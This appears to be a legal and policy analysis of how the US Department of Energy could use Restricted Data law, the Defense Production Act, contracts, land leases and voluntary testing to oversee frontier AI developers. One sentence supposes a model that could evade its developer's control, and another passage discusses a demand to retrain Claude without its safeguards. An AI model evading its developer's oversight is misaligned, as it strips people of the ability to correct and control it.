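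A subpoena for existing records does not require a company to run new experiments or to let government scientists question its model. DOE's boldest option would be to demand the model's weights as an electronic document and run the model on a laboratory computer. The company would argue that Congress authorized DOE to collect evidence, not to take a working product worth billions of dollars because it might produce evidence later. A judge might allow a narrower demand, such as a supervised demonstration, but the statute lists only testimony and documents. NNSA has so far avoided this dispute by testing models such as Anthropic's Claude by agreement.

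Restricted Data law also covers only nuclear dangers. A model could help someone create a virus or break into a power company's computers, or could evade its developer's control, without revealing anything about nuclear weapons. DOE could not use a suspected nuclear secret as a pretext to test for those abilities, and it would have no reason to intervene once the company had reliably removed the secret. Even an injunction against publishing the weights would lose its basis if the company could release a version without the nuclear knowledge.

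During the *Progressive* case, the Federation of American Scientists, which urged a settlement, warned that genetic engineering might one day produce knowledge too destructive to publish. Congress has not created an equivalent of Restricted Data for biology. Judge Warren wrote that he could have stopped the article even without a statute because the harm was so grave, and the Justice Department could cite that view in a case about a biological weapon. But the Attorney General would have to bring that claim, and DOE's authority over nuclear secrets would not strengthen it.

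## Defense Production Act powers delegated to the Secretary of Energy

The Defense Production Act (DPA), the law behind the 2020 meat order, covers far more than nuclear matters. The government can use it to require a company to put defense contracts first and hand over information, even if the company has never worked for the government. Presidents have divided these powers among several departments. The Secretary of Energy has those that concern energy, and the Secretary of Commerce has those that cover AI models and computing. DOE can therefore use the Act on an AI developer only in a few situations connected to energy or to DOE's own nuclear work, unless the President delegates more of these powers to it.

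### What the Act allows

Congress wrote the Act with seven titles during the Korean War. According to Taxpayers for Common Sense, Congress renewed only three of them in 1953 and dropped the powers to requisition property, cap prices and wages, settle labor disputes and control consumer credit.

Section 101(a) of Title I lets the President require any capable company to accept a contract that promotes the national defense and to perform it before its other work. Such a contract is called a rated order. The President can also allocate materials, services and facilities, deciding how much of a scarce resource goes to each use. Section 101(c), which Congress added during the energy crisis in 1975, allows both measures in order to "maximize domestic energy supplies".

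Title III lets the government expand an industry's capacity with loans, loan guarantees, purchases and promises to purchase. Title VII contains definitions and supporting powers, including a power to collect information (section 705) and a procedure for agreements among competing companies (section 708).

Most of these powers depend on a link to "national defense", which the Act defines broadly. According to *Executive Orders on AI* (Mehra 2025), a brief for the Mercatus Center, the definition covered military and atomic energy work in 1950. Congress added energy production in 1980 and, after the attacks of September 11, 2001, the protection of critical infrastructure, "whether physical or cyber-based". A President could plausibly argue that a model capable of shutting down hospitals or power companies affects national defense under this definition. It is harder to show that the Secretary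 of Energy is the right official to act.

### Who holds each power

President Obama divided the powers in *Executive Order 13603* (2012), which the law firm Covington's *Adjusting Certain Delegations* (2026) describes as the government's operating manual for the Act. The order assigns section 101(a) powers by type of resource. The Secretary of Energy has "all forms of energy", for example, while the Secretary of Agriculture has food and the Secretary of Defense has only water. The Secretary of Commerce has "all other materials, services, and facilities", which include chips, data centers and AI models.

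The order also divides the powers by purpose. A department can use section 101(a) only to support a program that an official has declared in writing to be necessary or appropriate for national defense. The Secretary of Defense decides this for military programs, the Secretary of Energy for energy programs, and the Secretary of Homeland Security for most others. A DOE program may need goods that Commerce controls, so the order tells each department to let others place rated orders where appropriate. Commerce's regulations let DOE do so for its atomic energy programs, which include the weapons laboratories.

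President Trump has changed the order twice in 2026. Commerce used to hold the section 101(c) power, and DOE decided only whether the goods in question were critical and essential. On March 13, the White House's *Adjusting Certain Delegations Under the Defense Production Act* (2026) also gave DOE the power, which it can use independently of Commerce. A second White House order of the same name (2026), signed on September 8, extended the power to the Secretary of the Interior and gave Interior a share of DOE's section 101(a) power over energy. If the Secretaries of Energy and the Interior disagree about energy, the dispute goes first to the National Energy Dominance Council, a White House body.

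| Power | Who holds it in December 2026 | Does it limit DOE to energy? |
|---|---|---|
| Rated orders and allocations, section 101(a) | Energy and Interior for energy, Commerce for AI models and computing, Defense for water | Yes, but Commerce lets DOE order other goods for atomic energy programs |
| Rated orders and allocations to maximize energy supplies, section 101(c) | Energy, Commerce and Interior | The purpose must be energy, but the goods can be anything |
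| Financing, Title III | Every department that buys for national defense, including all of those above | No, but the President decides which industries qualify for the main form of aid |
| Information and inspection, section 705 | Each department, to carry out its other powers under the Act | Only as far as the power it supports does |
| Voluntary agreements, section 708 | Each department with a delegated power | No |

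### DOE's rule and the penalties

DOE sets out how it uses Title I in 10 CFR Part 217, which repeats the limit to "all forms of energy". The text on CustomsMobile still cites a 1994 executive order that President Obama's order replaced, but the newer order kept existing regulations in force.

A rated order carries a priority rating and a delivery date. A supplier that normally sells the item must accept the order if it can meet the date, and must put it ahead of unrated work. The supplier can refuse if the buyer will not meet its regular terms of sale or payment, but it cannot charge the government more than it charges comparable customers. If rated orders are not enough to relieve a shortage, DOE can issue an allocation order, which can require a company to stop making an item or not to use it.

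Willfully disobeying an order under the Act is a crime punishable by up to a year in prison, a fine of up to $10,000, or both. A general sentencing law lets courts fine companies more, up to $200,000 or twice their gain from the offense. The government can also ask a court for an injunction, which would matter more to a frontier developer than the fine. If a company delays other customers' orders to comply, those customers cannot sue it for damages.

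### DOE orders computing or a model

If DOE sent the example company a rated order for a month of computing, or for use of its model, the order would fail under DOE's own rule because neither is a form of energy. DOE could argue that Executive Order 13603 defines energy to include its "use", and that a data center uses a great deal of electricity. But an aluminum smelter does too, and if using electricity made a business an energy resource, Commerce would have little left to control.

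DOE has authority over electricity, so in a shortage it could allocate power to a weapons plant ahead of a data center. Like an emergency order under the Federal Power Act, this would only delay a training run.

Section 101(c) offers a better basis for ordering computing, because it covers any "materials, equipment, and services" that help maximize energy supplies. DOE would have to find that the service is scarce, critical and essential to producing or conserving energy or to building energy facilities, and that the energy work cannot reasonably go ahead without an order. In January 2001, Presidents Clinton and Bush used Sections 101(a) and 101(c) to make natural gas suppliers keep selling to a California utility that the suppliers feared could not pay.

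If a national laboratory needed a particular model to finish urgent studies of new power plants, and the company had sold all its capacity, DOE could make a reasonable case for requiring the company to serve the laboratory first. That case would fail if a competitor's model could do the same work. DOE might more plausibly use the section to have a utility's order for transformers filled before a developer's order for its data center. The developer would wait longer for its equipment, but it would not have to tell DOE anything about its models.

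DOE could also place the order under Commerce's rules if it needed the computing for nuclear weapons work. The company would have to sell the weapons laboratories the same service it sells other customers, at a comparable price. It could refuse to rent out computers it uses only for its own training.

These routes let DOE obtain a service for energy or nuclear work, but they add little to its ability to test models, because DOE can already buy access to released models as an ordinary customer. A company would have good grounds to refuse an order for an unreleased model, because it does not yet supply that model. DOE could specify security measures for a system it is buying, but not for the rest of the company's business.

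A rated order is also a poor way to delay a release, since it requires a company to deliver something. DOE or Commerce could try an allocation order instead. But to control the general distribution of a material or service in the civilian market, a department must first find that it is scarce and essential to national defense, and that the government cannot otherwise meet its needs without serious disruption. The President must approve the finding. Computing may be scarce, but a company can copy finished model weights as often as it likes. Officials would want the delay because too many people could get the model, not because it was in short supply.

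### The Pentagon's threat to Anthropic

In February 2026, the Pentagon came closer than any other department has to ordering a frontier model under the Act. Anthropic already supplied the military but would not let it use Claude models for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance. On February 24, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth met Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. Bloomberg Law's *US Warns Anthropic to Allow Unrestricted Use of AI by Military* (2026) reports that officials threatened to invoke the Act, or to declare the company a supply-chain risk, if it did not accept the government's terms by that Friday.

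The Pentagon's own authority under section 101(a) covers only water, so it would have needed Commerce's authorization to place the order, as DOE would. The Pentagon routinely has that authorization for military purchases. It was less clear what the Pentagon could order. Rozenshtein (2026), in *What the Defense Production Act Can and Can't Do to Anthropic*, distinguishes between two demands. In the milder one, the military would get the existing Claude without the contractual limits on its use. The government could call this the same product on different terms, while Anthropic could call it a new product that the statute does not clearly let the government demand.

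In the more extreme version, the government would make Anthropic retrain Claude to remove safeguards built into the model. Rozenshtein thinks a retrained model looks much more like a new product. But he notes that the Act defines "services" to include the development of a critical technology item, and the government could argue that this covers retraining. He doubts that courts would accept this argument, partly because of the major questions doctrine.

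In *What to know about Defense Protection Act and the Pentagon's Anthropic ultimatum*, Grantham-Philips reported that some experts told the Associated Press such a use would be unprecedented. By that Friday the administration had apparently dropped the idea in favor of the supply-chain designation, according to Lawfare, so no court ruled on it.

DOE would face the same problem if it wanted to test a model properly for nuclear knowledge. When a model refuses a question about weapons, the tester does not learn whether it could have answered, so testers would prefer a version without the refusals. Developers sometimes make such versions for their own tests but do not normally sell them. DOE would therefore be ordering the example company to hand over an item it does not supply or, if it had no such version, to build one.

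### DOE demands safety test results

Section 705 is a more natural basis for this demand. It lets the President require reports from "any person" and inspect that person's records, "premises, or property" when necessary or appropriate to administer the Act. It also covers studies of whether American industry can support the national defense. Its language is broader than the Atomic Energy Act's subpoena power and, unlike DOE's energy survey authority, is not limited to energy data.

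President Biden relied on the Act for the reporting requirement in his 2023 order on AI, Executive Order 14110. The order said the government needed to verify the "continuous availability of safe, reliable, and effective AI". It directed the Secretary of Commerce to require companies to report on training runs above 10^26 operations, who held the model weights, how they protected the weights, and how the models had performed in adversarial safety tests. It also required owners of very large computing clusters to report the clusters. The White House announced in January 2024 that Commerce had begun compelling reports. That September, Commerce proposed a rule to collect reports every quarter, but President Trump revoked the order in January 2025 before Commerce had finished the rule.

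The requirement was a detailed form of notification, the first of the four demands. Companies had to disclose test results, but it did not require them to give government testers access. They had to describe their security without having to meet a federal standard, and they could release a model without waiting for approval. The Secretary of Energy's role was to advise Commerce on which models and clusters the requirement should cover.

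If DOE sent the example company a similar demand today, the company would first object that DOE lacks the delegation. Executive Order 13603 gives departments the section 705 power only "in carrying out the delegated authorities", and requires them to define the inquiry's scope and purpose before using a subpoena. The order assigns analyses of industry's capabilities to Commerce, in cooperation with other departments. Commerce still does such studies. In November 2026, Newsroom America carried an announcement that Commerce and the Pentagon would survey about 500 manufacturing organizations about obstacles to 3D printing for defense. A DOE demand for every safety test of dangerous abilities would not serve any power that DOE holds.

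A court might uphold a narrower demand. If DOE was considering a section 101(c) order for a model to help run power plants, it could ask how often the model made dangerous errors in that work. Title III gives DOE another possible argument, because the executive order does not confine DOE's financing powers to energy. DOE could say it was deciding whether to buy or finance AI for national defense and needed to know how secure the company's models were. The company would ask whether DOE had any money or plan for such a purchase. If it had neither, a court might conclude the inquiry was a pretext for safety oversight.

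Section 705 also requires the government to confirm that it cannot get adequate data from another agency. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a Commerce Department body, tests models by agreement with developers. If CAISI already had the results DOE wanted, DOE would have to explain why it needed to demand them from the developer.

DOE might go further and claim that its right to inspect "property" includes running the model. A company that refused to provide a copy would have difficulty denying that its weights are property. But it could argue that an evaluation goes beyond inspection, because it may take weeks, require the company's engineers and generate dangerous material that did not exist before. No court has decided whether section 705 covers such evaluations, and even Executive Order 14110 called only for their results.

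### Would a new delegation solve the problem?

The President could easily delegate more of the Act's powers to DOE. The September 2026 order added the Secretary of the Interior by changing a few phrases, and it took effect without a vote in Congress. With a similar order, the President could transfer authority over AI models and computing from Commerce to DOE, or direct DOE to study the AI industry under section 705.

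A new delegation would remove most of DOE's difficulty in ordering a company to supply computing. The Act clearly covers services, so DOE would need only a written finding that the program supported national defense and a company that sold the service it wanted. The delegation would not let DOE order an unreleased model that the company does not supply, or ban a release, because those limits come from the Act or from rules that implement it. To get around the grounds on which a company can refuse an order, DOE would have to change its rule and then defend the new rule as a fair reading of the Act.

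A new delegation would give DOE the same legal position on test results that Commerce had in 2023. An official with the proper authority would be using a broad statute to request information that the government had collected once before. No court reviewed Commerce's requirement before it ended, so it is still unclear whether the Act allowed it.

### The April 2026 energy determinations

DOE has used the Act most actively to pay companies. Before the government can use Title III to buy a product or support its production, the President must personally determine that the product is essential to national defense and that industry will not provide enough of it in time without help. On April 20, 2026, President Trump issued five such determinations covering much of the energy sector. According to Burr & Forman's *Unleashing the Defense Production Act to Boost Domestic Energy*, these determinations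 let DOE offer direct purchases, purchase commitments, loans and loan guarantees.

In October, the President announced up to $150 million for refineries, according to the Department of Energy's *Energy Department to Use Defense Production Act Funding to Restart American Refinery* (2026). DOE money has also gone to a pipeline that will carry natural gas from Pennsylvania to New York, according to Roll Call's *Defense Production Act funds steered to GOP-backed energy projects* (2026).

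The determinations don't require an AI developer to do anything. They might help it indirectly by funding power plants or grid equipment that its data centers need. If the developer itself wanted a loan, DOE could ask for security measures or access to its models in return, but the developer could borrow elsewhere. The determinations show how far a President can stretch "national defense" when he is offering money. A President could easily make as strong a case that frontier AI is essential to national defense as the one behind a refinery loan. But companies have no reason to sue over a subsidy they want, so the determinations are weak evidence of what courts would accept when the government gives an order.

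### Agreements among competitors

Section 708, unlike the other powers, gives companies a defense against antitrust lawsuits if they act under an agreement that the government has approved. Without that defense, the leading AI companies could be sued for conspiring to restrict competition if they agreed to delay their next models or to refuse customers who did not meet a security standard.

The process starts with a finding that conditions "may pose a direct threat to the national defense or its preparedness programs". President Trump made that finding about the defense industry in a memorandum to Hegseth on June 11, 2026, as quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Donald Trump invokes defense production act, citing limited capacity, supply chains*. An agency then consults the companies and sponsors the agreement. The Attorney General must also find that nothing less harmful to competition would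 achieve the agreement's purpose.

Executive Order 13603 delegates this power to DOE and does not limit it to agreements about energy. The department could in principle sponsor an agreement that covered all four demands, with developers promising to notify it of new models, let the laboratories test them, protect their weights and wait for the test results before releasing them. But the example company could decline to join, and would have an obvious reason to if it hoped to overtake its rivals.

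### Is the Act a regulatory statute?

The case for a broad reading starts with the Act's text. Dan Farber, a law professor, writes that it "seems to contemplate fairly heavy-handed economic control by the government", as befits a wartime law. In *Would You Believe That, by Law, Renewables are a National Defense Priority?* (2026), he suggests that a truly socialist president would benefit from reading it carefully. Section 101 lets the President allocate services on whatever conditions he thinks necessary or appropriate, and section 705 leaves him largely free to decide what information he needs. A department also has to learn how an AI product fails to know whether the military or a power company can rely on it, so on this view safety results are ordinary information about the quality of a supply.

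Mehra reads the Act much more narrowly. She argues that its purpose is to ensure the country has enough of what it needs for defense, and that past presidents mostly used it to address shortages of physical goods, such as ventilators during the pandemic. The 2023 reporting requirement gathered information without trying to increase the supply of anything. She also objects that Executive Order 14110 addressed matters such as discrimination, fraud and lost jobs, which have no direct connection to national security.

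That last objection is persuasive against the order's broader aims, but would be less so against a requirement limited to cyberattacks and weapons. Mehra accepts that national defense includes protecting critical computer systems. Her claim that information gathering falls outside the Act's goals is hard to reconcile with section 705, which expressly allows studies of industry. Her argument is stronger against a licensing system, because the Act doesn't set a safety standard for products, create a procedure for approving them or specify how officials should weigh a product's dangers against its benefits.

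The Act's history supports the same conclusion. Congress did not keep the power to requisition property, which would have given a department a much better argument for taking a company's model weights. In *The Defense Production Act*, written for the libertarian Cato Institute, Grabow (2026) complains that presidents of both parties have since turned a limited wartime law into a general tool for intervening in the economy. His evidence is largely about subsidies, though, and Congress has repeatedly renewed the law while presidents used it this way. A court could treat those renewals as acceptance of a broad definition of national defense, but not of new kinds of orders.

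The Pentagon's threat has intensified the dispute. The law firm Jones Walker called it probably the most expansive act of AI regulation in American history, carried out through a 72-hour ultimatum instead of a public rulemaking. Senator Elizabeth Warren, who supports a strong DPA, said Congress had not passed it to help officials "extort American companies", according to Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Threat From Hegseth Faces Democratic Criticism* (2026). She and Senator Andy Kim warned in a joint statement that using the Act as a weapon against companies would destroy the bipartisan consensus behind its renewals.

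A pending House bill, the *DPA Modernization Act of 2026*, would narrow the wording that supports the broad reading. It would remove "or appropriate" from section 101(a), so that officials could order only what was necessary. It would also remove "or appropriate, in his discretion" from section 705, allow controls on the general civilian market only in certain declared emergencies, normally for no more than a year, and raise the $10,000 fines to $100,000. The House Financial Services Committee sent the bill to the full House in April. Section 705 would still cover industry studies, so another reporting requirement would remain possible, but officials would have to show a closer link to defense.

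On balance, the Act gives the government a reasonable legal basis for collecting information about frontier models, a good one for buying services from their developers, and a weak one for setting general security standards or holding back a release. Commerce would be better placed than DOE to use the first two powers, because DOE would have to tie each demand to energy or nuclear work.

### The December 11 expiry

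Most of the Act's provisions are temporary, and Congress has recently renewed them for months at a time. They lapsed from October 1990 to August 1991 and again in October and November 2025, according to Taxpayers for Common Sense. A law passed in November 2025 revived them until January 30, 2026, and the annual defense bill extended them to September 30, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Reauthorizing the Defense Production Act* (2026).

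A temporary spending law moved the Act's expiry to December 11, 2026, according to its text in the Senate Appropriations Committee's *Division B—Authorizing Extensions* (2026). GovCon Wire's *New CR Blocks New Defense Production Starts* reports that the Senate passed the law 90 to 6 and the House passed it 370 to 48 before the President signed it in early September. The House modernization bill would renew the Act until 2031, but Congress has not passed it.

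The same December 11 deadline applies to most government funding. *December deadline to avoid US government shutdown looms* (Trapnell, 2026) reports that Congress had still not passed another extension at the end of November, and that a senator on the Appropriations Committee expected one lasting until February or March. A new spending law would renew the DPA only if it included a provision to do so, as the September law did.

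If the Act lapses, agencies cannot issue new rated contracts, though companies must keep performing existing ones, according to Haynes Boone's *Defense Production Act Lapse Effects on Rated Contracts and Orders*. The Congressional Research Service's *Reauthorizing the Defense Production Act* (2025) lists the sections that never expire, including the one on voluntary agreements. It is less clear whether the power to demand information would survive a lapse. Section 705 provides that this power continues for two years after the Act ceases to be in effect, but the expiry clause does not list section 705 among the exceptions. A developer that received a demand for its test results on December 12 could cite this discrepancy as another reason to refuse.

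## Obligations that developers accept by agreement

DOE already gets several things by agreement that the Defense Production Act gives it little power to order. Its weapons experts have tested a frontier model for nuclear knowledge, AI companies supply its laboratories with software and computing, and it is negotiating leases for data centers on its land. Each company agreed because it wanted something in return. How much DOE can ask for therefore depends on what it can offer and whether the company could get the same thing elsewhere.

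The department needs little legal authority to make these deals. Title 42 of the U.S. Code, *The Public Health and Welfare*, allows the Secretary to enter into "contracts, leases, cooperative agreements, or other similar transactions" that he considers necessary or appropriate to carry out his functions. He can commit money only if Congress has appropriated it.

### Research agreements and other transactions

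Companies usually work with a national laboratory under a cooperative research and development agreement, which the contractor that runs the laboratory signs with DOE's approval. The laboratory can contribute staff, equipment and supercomputer time but cannot pay the company. An AI developer might get help from the laboratory's physicists, and the laboratory might get to study a model before its release. The law lets both parties keep commercially valuable results confidential for up to five years.

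Such an agreement can include versions of all four demands, as long as they relate to the joint work. The developer might promise to tell the laboratory about new versions of the model, let its scientists test them, protect shared data, and wait for a DOE review before publishing weights trained on that data. If the developer broke a promise, the laboratory could stop work and demand its data back. But under DOE's standard terms, either side can leave on 30 days' notice, so a company that objected to a test could usually quit without breaking the agreement.

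"Other transactions" are agreements outside the normal rules for federal contracts and grants. In 2005 Congress authorized DOE to use them for research, development and demonstration projects. The Secretary must first find that an ordinary contract or grant would not be feasible or appropriate, and the company should pay at least half the cost where practicable. Almost every clause is negotiable, including who owns the results. DOE could, for example, pay a developer in stages for delivering successive models for testing, but it would struggle to describe a payment for delaying a commercial product as research.

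Signing an agreement can also give DOE the power to fine a developer. Section 234B of the Atomic Energy Act lets the department fine anyone who has a contract or agreement with it and breaks its rules for protecting classified information. Congress set the maximum at $100,000 per violation, and inflation adjustments have since raised it. DOE cannot use this section against the example company, which has signed nothing. If the company agreed to receive classified test results, DOE could fine it for mishandling them, though not for releasing the model.

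### Procurement contracts

When DOE buys an AI service, it can specify almost anything about the version it buys. It might require separate servers, staff with security clearances, testing before it accepts the product, and notice before the developer changes the model. The contract gives DOE no say over the version the developer sells to the public.

The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which President Trump signed on June 5, applies to the military, the intelligence agencies and other agencies, including NNSA, that use national security systems. It requires them to ensure, "through contractual clauses or other means", that no company can disable an AI system they depend on, or materially modify it without the government's knowledge and approval.

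A supplier that fails to perform can lose the contract and have to pay the government's extra cost of buying from someone else. If it knowingly bills the government while hiding a violation, it risks triple damages under the False Claims Act. NSPM-11 also directs agency heads to end contracts, as far as the law permits, with companies that have repeatedly acted against the memorandum's policies, though they can grant exceptions for up to a year. The law firm Crowell & Moring, in *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI and Streamline Procurement* (2026), reads this as aimed at AI companies that want to limit how the government uses their products. The memorandum does not require that the conduct concern the contract in question, so a developer could lose work at DOE because of a dispute with the Pentagon.

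Contractors also take on duties unrelated to the product. According to Crowell & Moring, President Trump ordered federal contractors on November 20, 2026, to notify the White House immediately when Congress asks about their work with the executive branch, and to withhold communications that officials consider privileged. Congress might therefore learn less about a model's failures if the developer tested it under a DOE contract.

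The law limits the conditions the government can attach to grants and contracts. In 2013 the Supreme Court struck down a requirement that groups receiving federal money to fight AIDS adopt a policy opposing prostitution, because the condition controlled what they said outside the funded program. A developer could cite that case to challenge a contract clause restricting what its public chatbot may say. In practice it would more likely turn down the contract, because it would still have millions of other customers.

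### The Genesis Mission

DOE's largest set of partnerships with AI companies is the Genesis Mission, which President Trump launched by executive order in November 2025 to speed up scientific research with AI. The following month, DOE announced collaboration agreements with 24 organizations, including Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI. By its first anniversary, the program had 297 research projects, and partners had provided $2.5 billion in AI tools and computing, according to the Department of Energy's *FACT SHEET* (2026).

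The companies benefit by working with laboratory scientists on hard problems and showing what their models can do. The order launching the program directed the Secretary to develop standard agreements covering trade secrets, cybersecurity, ownership of inventions and the vetting of people who use the government's data and computers. These terms mainly protect what belongs to the government. If a company trained a model on sensitive laboratory data, DOE could extend the terms to the company's own weights by requiring it to keep them on approved systems. A company that supplies only a finished model has no such data to protect.

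If a partner broke the rules, DOE could cut off its access to data and computers. But the department would also lose out, because the companies contributed the $2.5 billion in tools and computing. Officials who depend on those contributions are poorly placed to insist on pre-release testing, particularly when a rival agency might offer the same companies a contract that doesn't require it.

### Leases of DOE land

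DOE has more to offer a company that needs a very large site. In 2025 it invited bids for data centers at Idaho National Laboratory, Oak Ridge in Tennessee, Savannah River in South Carolina and Paducah in Kentucky. According to the law firm Perkins Coie's *Department of Energy Solicits Proposals for AI Data Centers and Co-located Power*, the tenant takes the land "as is, where is", builds and runs the project, arranges its own grid connection and eventually dismantles everything. DOE does not promise to buy any computing.

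Progress has varied by site. DOE chose the investment firm Brookfield to develop and run a 1.8-gigawatt campus at Paducah, with more than $100 billion of private money going into the data centers and their power supply. DOE's *Energy Department Announces Partnership to Expand Reliable, Affordable Energy Access* (2026) gives 2031 as the expected completion date. At Savannah River, the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA) selected the engineering contractor Amentum to negotiate a lease for a 1-gigawatt data center, but its *NNSA Selects Amentum for AI Data Center and Energy Project* (2026) states that this is not a final award. DOE turned down the Oak Ridge proposals for now to concentrate on signing leases at Paducah and at Portsmouth, Ohio, as Pounds reported in *DOE dialing back data-center investment in Oak Ridge*.

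The law gives DOE wide discretion over lease terms. When DOE leases unneeded property at a site it is closing or reconfiguring, such as Paducah, the Secretary can set any terms he "considers appropriate to promote national security or the public interest". These leases can run for more than ten years only through an option to renew, which the Secretary must find to be in the interest of national security or the public. Perkins Coie notes that DOE can also lease property at operating sites under its general leasing power in the Atomic Energy Act.

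President Biden planned to use leases to regulate frontier developers. His Executive Order 14141, printed in the Federal Register as *Advancing United States Leadership in Artificial Intelligence Infrastructure* (2025), told the Secretaries of Energy and Defense to lease land for data centers that could train frontier models. Bidders would have had to describe the training they planned. As far as the law allowed, the leases would have required tenants to:

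- follow government-selected standards for protecting model weights developed or stored at the site
- sign an agreement with the Commerce Department for research and evaluations of the models they developed or ran there
- report who was financing the site and its models, and exclude investors whom either Secretary considered a security risk
- take part in regular assessments of what their models meant for national security.

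Those terms covered notification, testing and security, but not a delay in release. Commerce would have run the evaluations and DOE would have enforced them as the landlord, a division of work that would suit DOE's legal position today.

President Trump revoked President Biden's order in July 2025, before DOE had asked for bids at any of the four sites, so no tenant ever had to accept its terms. His replacement order, *Accelerating Federal Permitting of Data Center Infrastructure* (Federal Register, 2025), directs DOE to offer land for data centers but doesn't call for any terms on model security or testing. The Secretary could still add such terms, because his power over leases comes from statute, not from Biden's order.

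A lease binds the tenant, however, and the tenants DOE has chosen are not AI developers. If the example company rented computers at Paducah, its contract would be with Brookfield or another operator, so DOE would have to require the operator to pass the lease terms on to its customers. The company could also train its model in a private data center and use the federal site only for other work. A lease can partly address this by covering every model that runs at the site, wherever the company trained it, as President Biden's order did.

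DOE could end the lease of a tenant that broke its terms. A tenant with billions of dollars of buildings on federal land would take that threat seriously, but DOE would hesitate to close a campus that it had promoted as one of the largest investments in Kentucky's history. Ending the lease also wouldn't stop a developer from moving its model weights to another data center. The lease binds DOE too, so if DOE signs one without terms that require testing and tries to impose them later, the tenant can refuse or sue for damages.

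### Exchanging energy and permits for security

The Washington think tank IFP proposed a bigger version of this bargain in early 2025. The government would create "Special Compute Zones" for data centers of at least 5 gigawatts, help finance their power plants and speed up their permits. In return, AI and computing companies would commit to protecting their models against foreign governments.

IFP argues that competition keeps security too low. A company that spends enough time and money to keep out China's best hackers may fall behind a rival that doesn't, even though the whole country suffers if someone steals a powerful model. Fast access to electricity could make up for that time and money. It is valuable because a new transmission line takes ten years on average, while electricity costs only about 5 percent as much as the hardware. IFP thought President Biden's lease terms were a start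 but too weak on security, and that his clean power requirement would deter companies that needed gas turbines.

A company could avoid these obligations by building somewhere else. IFP acknowledges that AI companies were already looking at the Persian Gulf, where governments offer cheap fuel and enormous investment funds. But it argues that the United States has better engineers and better protection against theft, and that American export controls make it risky to depend on chips abroad. The export control argument is weaker now because in May 2025 Commerce dropped a rule IFP had cited, which would have capped the number of chips in many foreign data centers.

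A developer can also avoid security conditions without leaving the country by building on private land and generating its own power, as xAI partly did in Memphis. It may still be able to get federal help. The July 2025 order that revoked President Biden's lease terms directs Commerce to arrange support for large data center projects, which could include loans, grants and tax incentives. It also directs agencies to speed up environmental reviews. A company has little reason to accept security conditions in return for help the government already offers without them.

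The bargain would work best for the largest sites, since few private locations can supply 5 gigawatts. DOE could gain leverage by combining land with a loan from its own lending office, because a lender can demand early repayment from a borrower that breaks its promises. But whatever the terms, a developer that needs computing next year will not wait for a campus that opens in 2031.

### Testing models for nuclear risks

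When a company wants its model tested for nuclear weapons risks, DOE offers expertise that the company cannot legally get anywhere else. Axios reported in November 2024 that NNSA had begun testing Anthropic's Claude in a top-secret environment that April. In this kind of test, people with security clearances ask the model about nuclear weapons and check its answers, and the company learns whether the model is dangerous.

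The work has also produced a safeguard, a classifier that separates worrying conversations about nuclear subjects from harmless ones. Anthropic announced in August 2025 that it had developed the classifier with NNSA and the national laboratories. NNSA supplied a list of warning signs at a level of secrecy that let it share them with Anthropic's engineers. The classifier was right about 96 percent of the time in preliminary tests, but those tests used artificial conversations, and real users are less predictable. Still, cooperation let NNSA tell Anthropic what to block without giving it the secrets, which a court would struggle to do in an injunction.

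Much of the government's contact with developers goes through the Commerce Department. In August 2024, CAISI's predecessor, the AI Safety Institute, signed agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI to receive major new models before and after their release. The Congressional Research Service notes that these agreements did not require public reporting on the tests and did not include every frontier developer. That November, the institute set up a task force for national security testing whose members included DOE and ten of its laboratories.

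Under this arrangement, CAISI, the Commerce Department body, has access to the models, while NNSA holds the nuclear secrets. If a company has signed only with CAISI, NNSA can't test its model unless that agreement lets CAISI share it. A company that withdrew from either agreement would face few legal consequences. The government could sue for breach of contract, but courts usually award money in such cases, and the loss from a missed test would be hard to value.

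### DOE's role before and after NSPM-11

Voluntary testing of AI models for nuclear risks had a clear presidential mandate for less than two years. President Biden's national security memorandum of October 2024 (NSM-25) put DOE, through NNSA, in charge of the government's testing of frontier models for nuclear and radiological risks, according to *DOE and NNSA Advance Historic Effort to Harness AI National Security Mission* (2024). It also gave DOE a role in coordinating assessments of chemical and biological threats. The memorandum assigned work to officials and did not require any company to hand over a model.

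NSPM-11 "rescinds and replaces" that memorandum and its associated guidance. The new text does not mention nuclear or radiological testing of AI models. It gives the job of writing standard test methods for national security AI to the Pentagon, acting through the National Security Agency (NSA), and to the Director of National Intelligence. The Secretary of Energy has several other tasks:

| Task in NSPM-11 | DOE's part |
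|---|---|
| Help companies secure advanced AI | One of four leads, with the Pentagon, the Director of National Intelligence and the NSA |
| Develop AI for national security through the Genesis Mission | Sole lead, working with other agencies |
| Set up exchanges of data and models among agencies | One of four leads |
| Plan secure computing facilities and an AI test range | Helps the White House |
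| Write basic AI security practices for national security agencies | Helps the Pentagon, the Director of National Intelligence and the NSA |

The first task comes closest to the four demands. By early October 2026, the four leads were supposed to develop partnerships that might include joint adversarial testing, employee vetting and help protecting data centers. The White House text limits these partnerships to "willing private-sector companies". Under this provision, DOE can offer a developer a security review but cannot make the developer accept the results.

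NNSA has lost its mandate to lead the testing of AI models for nuclear risks, but it can still legally test them. NSPM-11 expressly leaves intact the authority that statutes give to each department, and the Secretary's contracting power still covers agreements that serve his nuclear weapons functions. The administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 also put CAISI in charge of evaluating frontier models for national security risks, with help from agencies that have the relevant expertise, which for nuclear weapons means NNSA. In practice, the tests have lost priority, because an NNSA official who wants staff, money or another agency's cooperation for them can no longer point to a presidential instruction to lead them.

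### Executive Order 14409

Three days before NSPM-11, the President set up a different testing process in Section 3 of Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). That section assigns the work to the Treasury, the Pentagon through the NSA, and the Department of Homeland Security through its cybersecurity agency, CISA. They must consult White House advisers and Commerce. The section does not name DOE, which can take part only under a general phrase about coordinating with "other agencies, as appropriate".

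The order calls for a classified process to measure how good models are at cyber operations and to set the level at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The NSA's director decides which models qualify. A model with extensive knowledge of nuclear weapons but mediocre cyber abilities would fall outside the process, so the order does not replace the role DOE lost in testing models for nuclear risks.

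A developer that volunteers can ask the government whether a model it is building qualifies. If it does, the developer can give the government access to the model for up to 30 days before releasing it to "other trusted partners", such as companies that run critical infrastructure. The developer and the government choose these partners together. The public release may come later than this limited one.

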